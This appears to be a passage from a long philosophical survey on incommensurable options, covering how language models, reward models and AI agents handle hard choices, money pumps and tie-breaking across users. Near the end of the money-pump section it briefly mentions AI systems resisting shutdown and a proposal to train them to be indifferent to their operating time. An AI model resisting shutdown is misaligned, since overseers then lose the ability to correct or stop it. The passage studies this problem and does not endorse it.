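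More than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips were still in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the people's coin flips. But this is a harsh measure, because the prompts described the patients and not the person whose answer the model had to predict. If a quarter of people flipped a coin on each pair, and the model also did so a quarter of the time, it would match the human rate exactly. Yet three-quarters of its coin flips would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss three-quarters of the people's coin flips. The experiment shows that models can learn to give an indecisive answer, but it doesn't show whether they can learn which pairs call for one.

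### Bundles that the stated preferences do not rank

Moral choices rarely have an agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether "neither" is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by using questions with provable answers. In one task, the prompt contains someone's ranking of single items and a question about which of two bundles she prefers.

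Suppose someone likes apples best, then pears, plums and figs. An apple and a plum are better for her than a pear and a fig, because she prefers the apple to the pear and the plum to the fig. But her ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers an apple and a fig to a pear and a plum. It settles a comparison only if we can pair each item in one bundle with its own item in the other that she likes at least as much.

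The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B. On almost every unsettled pair, all four chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. Only a few responses stated this rule as an assumption, and counting them as correct barely changed the results.

Another task lists her preferences between some pairs of items and then asks about a pair not on the list. The answer is settled if a chain of listed preferences connects the two items. When there was no chain, Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer anyway, for example by counting how many other items each one beat, or objected that the prompt was faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too soon and call two items incomparable when a chain did exist, which partly explains why they scored well on the pairs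 without one.

A moral test could go wrong in the same way. If a model says that neither legal aid nor palliative care is better, it may have recognised that they are incommensurable, or it may have stopped comparing them. A tester therefore also needs pairs that look difficult but have a better option, to see whether the model finds it.

Models recognised unsettled questions more often when they could choose the answer "there is not enough information to decide". In the task with chains, this option helped Gemini, but Claude chose it even when the stated preferences settled the question.

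### Missing information and missing rankings

"Not enough information" is the right answer in these tasks because the prompt gives only some of the person's preferences. She may have a firm preference between one apple and 20 pears that the prompt leaves out. But if legal aid and palliative care are incommensurable, neither is better even when the city official knows exactly how many evictions and how much suffering each service would prevent. She would then be wrong to say that she needs more information.

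Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this distinction with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must either join the Free French forces or stay with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much happier his mother would be. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think there is always an answer, even if nobody can know it.

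A tester could check whether a model can apply the distinction by putting the city's invented scores in a prompt. Palliative care would score 2 for justice and 8 for relief, and legal aid would always score 2 for relief. The prompt would explain that if several weights are acceptable, one service is better only if its total is higher under every acceptable weight.

| What the prompt says about the weight on justice | Legal aid's justice score | Correct answer |
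|---|---|---|
| Every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, and none is uniquely correct | 8 | Neither is better, and they are not equally good |
| Exactly one weight is correct and lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but nobody knows which | 8 | Not enough information |
| Either of the above | 12 | Legal aid is better |

A model that gives the same answer in the first two rows is confusing a missing ranking with missing information. If it also declines to answer in the last row, it is probably reacting to the mention of several weights without working out what follows from them. A model that passes can use the distinction when a prompt explains it, but may not apply it to moral choices described in ordinary words.

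### Training on forced comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two replies. They first train a second system, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that people prefer, and then train the language model to write replies that score well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people making these comparisons usually have no way to say that two replies are incomparable.

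In one formal model of choice, forcing a rational person to choose can provably make her look error-prone. She judges options by two standards. If she has to choose between options that the standards rank differently, she combines the standards using a weight that varies slightly each time.

Suppose the official's weight on justice varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. She always chooses improved legal aid (A+) over plain legal aid (A), because it is better at any weight. She chooses A over palliative care (B) half the time. She chooses A+ over B whenever her weight is above 0.48, which is about 66 per cent of the time.

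A reward model that gives each option one score, with the same amount of random error for every pair, is a single-ordering noise model, so it can't reproduce this. It treats the official's changing choices as errors about a ranking she never had. In Benavoli and colleagues' formula, the apparent error grows as the two standards conflict more. With the city's scores, it is 24 times as large for A and B as for A+ and A.

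Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a single score can't represent a pair in which neither option is preferred and the two aren't equally preferred. Better data alone would therefore not solve the problem. They suggest giving each option several scores, or a range of values, to make hard choices visible. A range would not be enough for the city's choice between legal aid and palliative care, because both have the same range of totals. Several scores would measure justice and relief separately, but the system would still need information about which trade-offs between them are acceptable.

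A language model may still answer "neither" even though the training data lacks that label. People compare replies, not the services that the replies discuss, so they might prefer a reply saying that neither service is better to one that confidently recommends legal aid. Training would then make the model say "neither" more often. If people preferred confident recommendations, training would make it say "neither" less often. Both papers argue from theory and do not measure which of these happens.

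Developers could also collect choices in which people may keep both options. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden standards who could keep both options when each was better by one standard. From 100 of her choices, their method recovered two standards that would produce the same choices. A simulation with simple numerical options doesn't show that the method would work with moral judgments about legal aid and palliative care.

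### Wang's case against optimisers

Wang argues that AI agents can't identify incommensurable options because they are designed to find the best one. One common method adds up an option's scores on several objectives, using fixed weights. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, may combine scores for safety, comfort and progress into one total and select the path with the best total. For any two paths, either one has a better total or they tie, so the software can never find that they are incommensurable.

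Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In a study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States, identified those that no other policy beat in this way, and left the choice among them to policymakers.

Pareto optimisation can keep two options even when one is clearly better. In Wang's example, it keeps both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each is better in one respect. In the city's case, it would keep both palliative care and a legal-aid service that scored 12 for justice, although the legal aid would be better on every permissible weight. Pareto optimisation can't identify ties either, because it may also keep two baskets of fruit that a shopper values equally.

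Wang concedes that this argument may not apply directly to language models, because they predict text and do not optimise over services or policies. A language model can write that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang regards this as playing the role of a decision-maker and says no study has shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable. The kidney study and the bundle tasks are consistent with that claim, because neither offered incommensurability as an answer separate from a tie or missing information.

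He also doubts that developers could train a model to predict which options people find incommensurable. He argues that most people don't know the concept and that a few experts wouldn't be representative. But researchers can learn more from simple questions than he assumes. Messerli and Reuter's participants didn't need to know the word "incommensurable" to give answers that distinguished many hard comparisons from ties.

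A model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over its possible answers, can be a misleading sign of a hard choice. With two answers, entropy is highest at 50–50. An even split may reflect a hard choice, but Wang objects that a model might also divide its probability evenly because the options are equally good or because it is uncertain which is better. Entropy can also be low when neither option is better. For example, a model that habitually names legal aid whenever neither service is better would have almost no entropy in those cases.

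### What choices can and cannot separate

Wang concludes that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of choices between A and B, but the small-improvement test, which Wang himself uses to explain incommensurability, can also be carried out with choices. It can rule out equality if the chooser notices the improvement and chooses only on the options' merits.

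Uncertainty is harder to exclude. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish incomparability from a limited ability to tell close options apart. Suppose a chooser has one complete ranking but can detect only differences larger than a fixed amount. She might notice that A+ is better than A but still find both too close to B to judge. But if she can also tell that a further improved version, A++, is better than A+, she must be able to tell that A++ is better than B, because A++ is more than twice the fixed amount above A, while B is at most that amount above A.

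| Why she has no preference between A and B | A+ against B | A++ against B | After she learns every relevant fact about A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are equally good | A+ wins | A++ wins | Still no preference |
| They are too close to tell apart | May have no preference | A++ wins | May have no preference |
| She lacks important facts | May have no preference | May have no preference | May prefer one |
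| They are incommensurable | May have no preference | May have no preference | Still no preference |
| One is better, but nobody can know which | May have no preference | May have no preference | Still no preference |

The second row assumes that the smallest detectable difference is the same for every pair. If services of different kinds are harder to compare than two versions of legal aid, it may take more than two improvements to settle the choice.

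The last column requires a different kind of test. A tester could supply facts that the model says it needs, or give it the option of commissioning a study before deciding. Only an adviser who lacks relevant facts has a reason to commission the study. Either test would still provide evidence from choices, so Wang's claim is too strong for ordinary uncertainty as well as for ties.

But the last two rows are identical, because an official will behave the same way whether the services are incommensurable or one is better and nobody can know which. Asking a model which of these it believes would add little, since it could have learned either answer from philosophical writing.

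### A panel of reward models

Wang proposes giving an AI agent several reward models with slightly different weights to help it identify hard choices. The agent prefers an option only if all the reward models rank it higher. It is indifferent if they all score the options equally, and it classifies the choice as hard if they disagree. The idea comes from the permissible-orderings model, in which Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the orderings to members of a jury.

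Given the city's scores, three reward models with justice weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would reproduce the official's three judgments. But if legal aid scored 12 for justice, all three would rank it above palliative care. The agent would therefore pass the small-improvement test without treating every trade-off as hard.

The result depends on the weights that the developers choose. If they use only 0.45 and 0.55, the reward models would all rank a legal-aid service that scored 10 for justice above palliative care, although a weight of 0.4 would reverse that ranking. If 0.4 is a reasonable weight, the agent would miss a hard choice. The unanimity rule does not specify which weights are reasonable.

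Reward models can also disagree for the wrong reason. If each learned from different examples, their conflict reflects uncertainty about people's values or the facts. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which assumes there is one correct set of weights but allows for uncertainty about it. The disagreement means something different in each case, but the agent's output looks the same. Developers would have to make sure that the reward models make the same factual predictions and differ only in weights that people have judged acceptable.

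The rule can also label trivial choices as hard. If one service scored 8 for justice and 2 for relief, and another scored 7.99 and 2.01, the three reward models would disagree. Raising the first service's justice score by 0.01 would make them unanimous, whereas plain legal aid needs more than three extra points to beat palliative care. An agent would be more useful if it reported how large an improvement would settle the choice than if it reported only "hard". Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. He also expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one reward model.

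### Halting for human input

Wang thinks a machine that has identified a hard choice can hand it to a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it prefers one option. He calls the last of these "resolving" the choice, and compares it to Sartre's student deliberating until he becomes someone who prefers to fight. He thinks no current AI can revise its objectives as freely as people do, and warns that an AI that could might start to pursue goals people don't share.

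Wang reports Ruth Chang's view that machines that make choices for people and share their values should face hard choices too, and should then stop and wait for human input. This fits Chang's view that a person can commit herself to one of two options on a par. The official could commit the city to helping tenants, but a machine picking on her behalf would not make that commitment.

Wang objects that stopping would defeat the purpose of many automated systems. A car may face many hard trade-offs on one journey, and handing each one to the driver could be dangerous. The objection is strong for driving and high-speed trading, but not for the city's choice, where a short delay would do little harm and the official has the authority to decide. Wang accepts that identifying hard choices makes most sense when decisions are infrequent and not urgent.

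He also asks why machines should have to recognise hard choices, since people have long let ordinary software decide for them without requiring this. He answers that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised than ordinary software, so their inability to recognise hard choices matters more.

Forced comparisons could make a machine less likely to stop and ask a person. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a machine can act, do nothing, or ask a person, who may approve its plan or switch it off. They prove that asking is never the machine's best option if it is certain of what she wants and believes that her choices contain random errors. A rational person who has to choose between incomparable options looks error-prone in this way. If she can say that the options are incomparable, asking is no longer ruled out. The proof depends on a simple model of both players,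 but it shows that Chang's proposal requires both an instruction to stop and a way for the machine to represent the official's answer that neither service is better.

### Whether arbitrary picks abandon alignment

Stopping for every hard choice also takes a great deal of human time. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that whenever a system with several objectives has to act, it must give the objectives weights after all, ask a person (which isn't practical on a large scale), or break the tie arbitrarily. Spizzirri regards arbitrary tie-breaking as giving up the claim that the system is aligned with human values.

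This criticism is too harsh if the two options really are incommensurable, because then A and B have no correct ranking for a system to follow. The system can still respect human values by never selecting A over A+, and by selecting legal aid whenever it is better than palliative care. It then picks arbitrarily only when neither option is better by those values.

The charge is much stronger against the kind of system Spizzirri describes, which picks at random from everything that Pareto optimisation leaves. Such a system might choose the cake, as Wang's example shows. Spizzirri also moves too quickly from the view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure to the conclusion that options have no complete ranking. Even without a common measure, many options that serve different values can have a clear order, and the system should follow it.

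How a system picks also matters. If many cities used the same model, and it always named legal aid because the description was shorter, seriously ill people would lose out in every city for a reason that has nothing to do with their claims. Each selection might be permissible, but a random draw in each city would at least not disadvantage the same group every time.

Even a fair draw may be inappropriate for some choices. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems unfitting for a choice as serious as the student's. He adds that randomising partly releases the chooser from accountability, because the result no longer depends on the chooser's own state. The city's choice is more like the student's than the choice of holiday, so the official may want to make it herself.

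She can do that only if the system reports that it found neither service better. If it says it picked legal aid at random, she can accept the pick or decide for herself. If it presents the same pick as a judgment that legal aid is better, she may tell the palliative-care team that their case was weaker when it wasn't.

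## Sequences of choices between incommensurable options

If neither legal aid nor palliative care is better than the other, the city official may fund either. But cities set a budget every year, so a language model that advises them answers similar questions repeatedly. A series of choices can leave a city with something worse than it started with, even if each choice was permissible.

### Two kinds of money pump

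The best-known money pump exploits a cycle of strict preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells a story from 1955 about an academic who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean lets him exchange one contract for the next at $20 a time. After three exchanges he has his original offer again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

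If he knew about all three exchanges in advance, he would avoid being pumped for all $60. He can predict that if he held the associate professorship, he would pay to become a full professor. So if he gave up the assistant professorship, he would end up back with his first offer, $60 poorer. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he pays $20 for it and stops. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the pump, but argues that other versions work even on people who look ahead.

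This pump can't exploit the official because her judgments contain no strict cycle. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the pump also fails against other kinds of intransitive preference. For example, it doesn't work on someone who thinks that palliative care (B) is exactly as good as both plain legal aid (A) and improved legal aid (A+), but that A+ is better than A.

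The official is also vulnerable to a different pump, which consists of the two swaps that Chang described for options on a par. The city funds A+, which she may exchange for B at no cost, and a year later she may exchange B for A. If she makes both exchanges, the city has the legal-aid service it started with, minus the extra hours, although neither exchange was for a worse option. If someone then offers to restore the extra hours for a small fee, she has good reason to pay. She is then back where she began, but with less money, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about a similar case.

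On the invented scores used earlier, palliative care is incommensurable with any legal-aid service that scores between 6 and 11 for justice. The city could therefore lose a lot in two exchanges, first swapping a legal-aid service that scores 10.9 for palliative care, then swapping palliative care for a legal-aid service that scores 6.1.

But the official's preferences don't require her to make these exchanges. The academic prefers each new contract to the one he holds, whereas she could just as reasonably have kept A+. Gustafsson and Espinoza therefore called pumps like hers "non-forcing". If she tosses a coin over each exchange, she ends up with A a quarter of the time, which is also how often her forced choices formed an apparent cycle. Choosing by habit can be worse than choosing by chance, since an official who always picks the service with the shorter description would exchange A+ for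 B and then B for A every time.

### Whether the loss is irrational

Gustafsson treats a money pump as evidence of irrationality if someone who knew the whole set-up in advance ends up paying for what she could have kept for free. He argues that money pumps support completeness as well as the ban on cyclic preferences. If he is right, the official's mistake is that she doesn't rank the two services at all.

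However, Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones. The city's case suggests why. The official's preferences allow her to end up with A, but this counts against the preferences only if no reasonable rule for choosing would have stopped her.

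John Broome denies that ending up worse off is irrational in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks choosing one option over another also means choosing it over anything worse than that other option. So when the official chooses B over A+, she also chooses it over A. She may still change her mind and take A later, but only if she disowns her earlier choice, because she can't sensibly stand by both.

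Nien-hê Hsieh makes the more practical point that constant switching can defeat the purpose of choosing. A career needs sustained effort to succeed, and a palliative-care team that the city closes after a few months may do little good. This is a reason not to switch often, but it wouldn't rule out the official switching twice before either service had opened.

### Rules for avoiding the loss

The simplest rule is to exchange an option only for one that is at least as good. Peterson (2015) reports in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* that Espinoza defended this rule in an unpublished paper. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, suggested a similar policy for artificial agents, which would exchange an option only for one they strictly prefer. Under either rule, the official keeps A+.

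Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who defends incomplete preferences, replies in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that Wentworth's policy can make an agent miss a sure gain. Suppose the city funds A and can get A+ only by switching to B first. An official who follows the policy refuses B, so the city stays with A and misses A+.

Broome's view suggests a different rule, that one should never take an option worse than one already turned down. This rule allows the official to exchange A+ for B but not then B for A. The rule doesn't help if she starts with A, because in refusing B she turns down only a route to A+, not A+ itself.

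To avoid both losses, she has to compare whole plans. Under the rule Thornley calls "Caprice", an agent who foresees that B will lead to A+ makes at least the first exchange. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. (Petersen and Peterson are different authors.) At each point, the agent picks any plan that is still open and acceptable and that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier point.

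If the city starts with A+, the official can plan to end with A+, B or A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so she picks one of the other two plans. Suppose she switches to B. The next year, B and A are both acceptable in themselves, but she keeps B because ending with A is worse than keeping A+, which she could have done at the start.

| Rule | City has A+, and can switch to B and then to A | City has A, and can switch to B and then to A+ |
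|---|---|---|
| Pick freely whenever neither option is better | May end with A | May stay with A |
| Switch only to something better | Keeps A+ | Stays with A |
| Never take anything worse than an option already turned down | Ends with A+ or B | May stay with A |
| Never follow a plan that was worse than another | Ends with A+ or B | Ends with B or A+ |

Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available one, provided its preferences contain no cycle in which it finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The official meets this condition. Someone who thinks B is exactly as good as both A and A+, but that A+ is better than A, violates it, even though those preferences contain no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences. Versions of the result also hold when the agent is uncertain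 about the future.

The rule only breaks ties between plans that are already acceptable, so it never makes the official act against a preference. A person with cyclic preferences may need something more demanding. In money pumps that he can't escape through foresight, he could protect himself by being resolute, which means keeping to a plan even when he would now prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson rejects this defence and thinks its problems become apparent when it is spelled out in detail. Whether or not he is right, the official's picks are much easier to defend than a strict cycle, because she can avoid her loss without overriding any of her judgments about which service is better.

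An opponent can still object that Petersen's rule gives the past too much weight. Once the city has given up A+, it must choose between B and A. Another city that never had A+ may face the same choice and be free to take A, and the opponent asks why a lost option should matter to one city and not the other. The best answer is that the lost option doesn't affect which service is better. But neither is better, so the official has to choose on some other basis, and avoiding a wasteful plan is a sensible one.

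A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences. Petersen's article replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to choose the water. This is a good reply if the question is what the mule was permitted to do, but an observer who sees only the walk can't tell this mule from one that prefers hay.

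Such agents are of interest partly because of a proposal to train AI systems to have no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation, so that they don't resist shutdown. But Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this can greatly reduce their performance.

### Hare's two boxes

So far the official has known which service each choice would bring. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raised a puzzle about choosing between incommensurable options when chance decides which one the chooser gets. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two holidays. A woman has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either doesn't change that. A fair coin decides which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box, whichever voucher it contains.

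| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

The argument for taking the larger box has three steps. Without the $20, each box offers an even chance of either holiday, so she should be indifferent between the boxes. The larger box is better with the $20 than without it, however the coin landed. If she is indifferent between two things and prefers a third to one of them, she should also prefer it to the other. She should therefore prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box. The third step doesn't conflict with the small-improvement argument, because she is indifferent between the original boxes, although not between the holidays.

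Hare argues that any reason to choose the regular box is an equally good reason to choose the larger one, which also contains $20.

The opposing argument considers each side of the coin separately. If it landed heads, the larger box contains skiing and $20, which she doesn't prefer to the beach. If it landed tails, the larger box contains the beach and $20, which she doesn't prefer to skiing. So she already knows that she doesn't prefer the prize in the larger box to the one in the regular box. If she saw how the coin had landed, she could take either box, and it seems odd that she should lose this freedom merely because she hasn't looked.

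Doody lists Hare, Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader on one side, and Miriam Schoenfield, Bales, Cohen and Handfield on the other. They disagree about whether it matters which prize goes with heads and which with tails when the chances are the same. Doody points out that the best reason for accepting either side's principle is also a reason for rejecting the other's.

Francis and Gustafsson argue for the larger box. They deny that people should always adopt the attitude they know they would have with full information. Suppose both boxes contained the same holiday and a coin toss determined which one also held $20. The woman would know that she would stop being indifferent between the boxes once she saw the contents, but she should still be indifferent before then.

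They also consider the reasons for her preferences, and the city's scores show how. Suppose the sweetened box contains either legal aid, scoring 8.5 for justice and 2 for relief, or palliative care, scoring 2 and 8.5. The other box contains the plain version of one of these services, scoring 8 and 2 or 2 and 8. The sweetened box has an expected score of 5.25 on each value, and the other has 5 on each. Every permissible weighting therefore favours the sweetened box, although no permissible weighting could settle what the official ought to prefer once the boxes were open. The argument is strong if she cares about a service only for the justice and relief it provides. It will not persuade someone who thinks that only a comparison of the actual contents can require a preference.

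A tempting defence of the opposing view leads to a strict cycle. On this defence, we compare gambles case by case, ignore any case in which neither result is better, and prefer a gamble if its result is better in at least one of the remaining cases and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson derive the cycle by applying this rule to three gambles with three equally likely cases.

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
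|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble beats the second in case 1, because A+ is better than A, and neither gamble is better in the other two cases. For the same reason, the second beats the third in case 2, and the third beats the first in case 3. Someone who followed this method would have a strict cycle of preferences even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same services. Opponents of Hare can avoid the cycle by claiming only that she needn't prefer either box.

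Peterson shows that Hare's theory, prospectism, permits a series of choices that the chooser knows in advance will end in a loss. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement that avoids this problem.

### Models without a record

A language model needs a record of the options the city has turned down to avoid taking something worse than one of them. Within one conversation, the earlier messages provide that record. A new conversation has none unless the developer has given the model a memory or the user describes what happened before.

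Suppose the official asks in March whether to exchange A+ for B, and the model picks B. In September she starts a new conversation and asks whether to exchange B for A. An official from a city that never had A+ could ask the same question. The model cannot tell the two officials apart, so it may pick A, leaving the first official with a worse option than the A+ she started with.

Two users can also suffer a loss between them. The first city funds A+ and asks about switching to B, while the second funds B and asks about switching to A. Each consults a separate copy of the model, and both copies recommend switching. The two cities began with an improved legal-aid service and a palliative-care team between them. They end with a palliative-care team and a legal-aid service without the extra hours.

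Whether this is a waste depends on the same question as the puzzle about the boxes, with the two cities in place of heads and tails. Neither city switched to a worse service. The result is worse only if we look at the services the cities have in total and don't mind which city has which. A developer whose model advises both cities has good reason to look at it this way, at least if the cities' needs are similar. Tenants in the second city might disagree, because they have gained legal aid.

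With many users, the loss becomes predictable. Suppose 1,000 cities are in the first city's position and 1,000 in the second's, and each copy of the model tosses a coin. About 500 cities switch from A+ to B, and about 500 switch from B to A. There are still about 1,000 services of each kind, but about 500 of the legal-aid services lack the extra hours.

### Fixed policies, random picks and the user's choice

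A developer could prevent these losses by having the model break every tie with the same permissible ordering. With a weight of 0.49 on justice, for example, the ordering is A+, B, A. The first city then keeps A+, and the second keeps B. If the model recommends a switch only when the new option ranks higher, no series of switches can take a city from A+ to A. The model doesn't need a record, because it uses the same ordering in every conversation.

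A fixed policy avoids the loss only if its tie-breaks combine with the clear comparisons to form a complete ranking, and the model applies that ranking whatever the wording. Always picking the service with the shorter description, for example, is a fixed policy that guarantees the loss. Applying a ranking consistently may be difficult in practice, since Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of two descriptions usually changed a model's results. A single ordering also favours the same people everywhere, as a shared picking habit does. With a weight of 0.49, every city that had to choose between A and B would fund palliative care.

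Random picks avoid this, but they cause the losses described above. As a compromise, the developer could draw one ordering at random for each city and use it in every conversation with that city. The draw could be computed from the city's name, so the model wouldn't need to remember earlier advice. No city would then lose through its own switches. Losses between cities would still be possible, because the first city might draw a weight of 0.45, which favours B over A+, and the second a weight of 0.55, which favours A over B.

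The model could instead say that neither service is better and leave the choice to the official. She probably remembers that the city once had the extra hours, which the model wouldn't in a new conversation, and she can commit the city to one service for several years. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* warns that building complete preferences into a recommender system may lead to behaviour that the user doesn't want. Asking the official is slower, and officials in different cities could still collectively lose the extra hours because they don't see each other's choices.

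Within one city, the model can make a loss less likely by asking what the city funds now and what it has recently given up. If the official mentions A+, the model should point out that A is the same service with fewer hours before she chooses.
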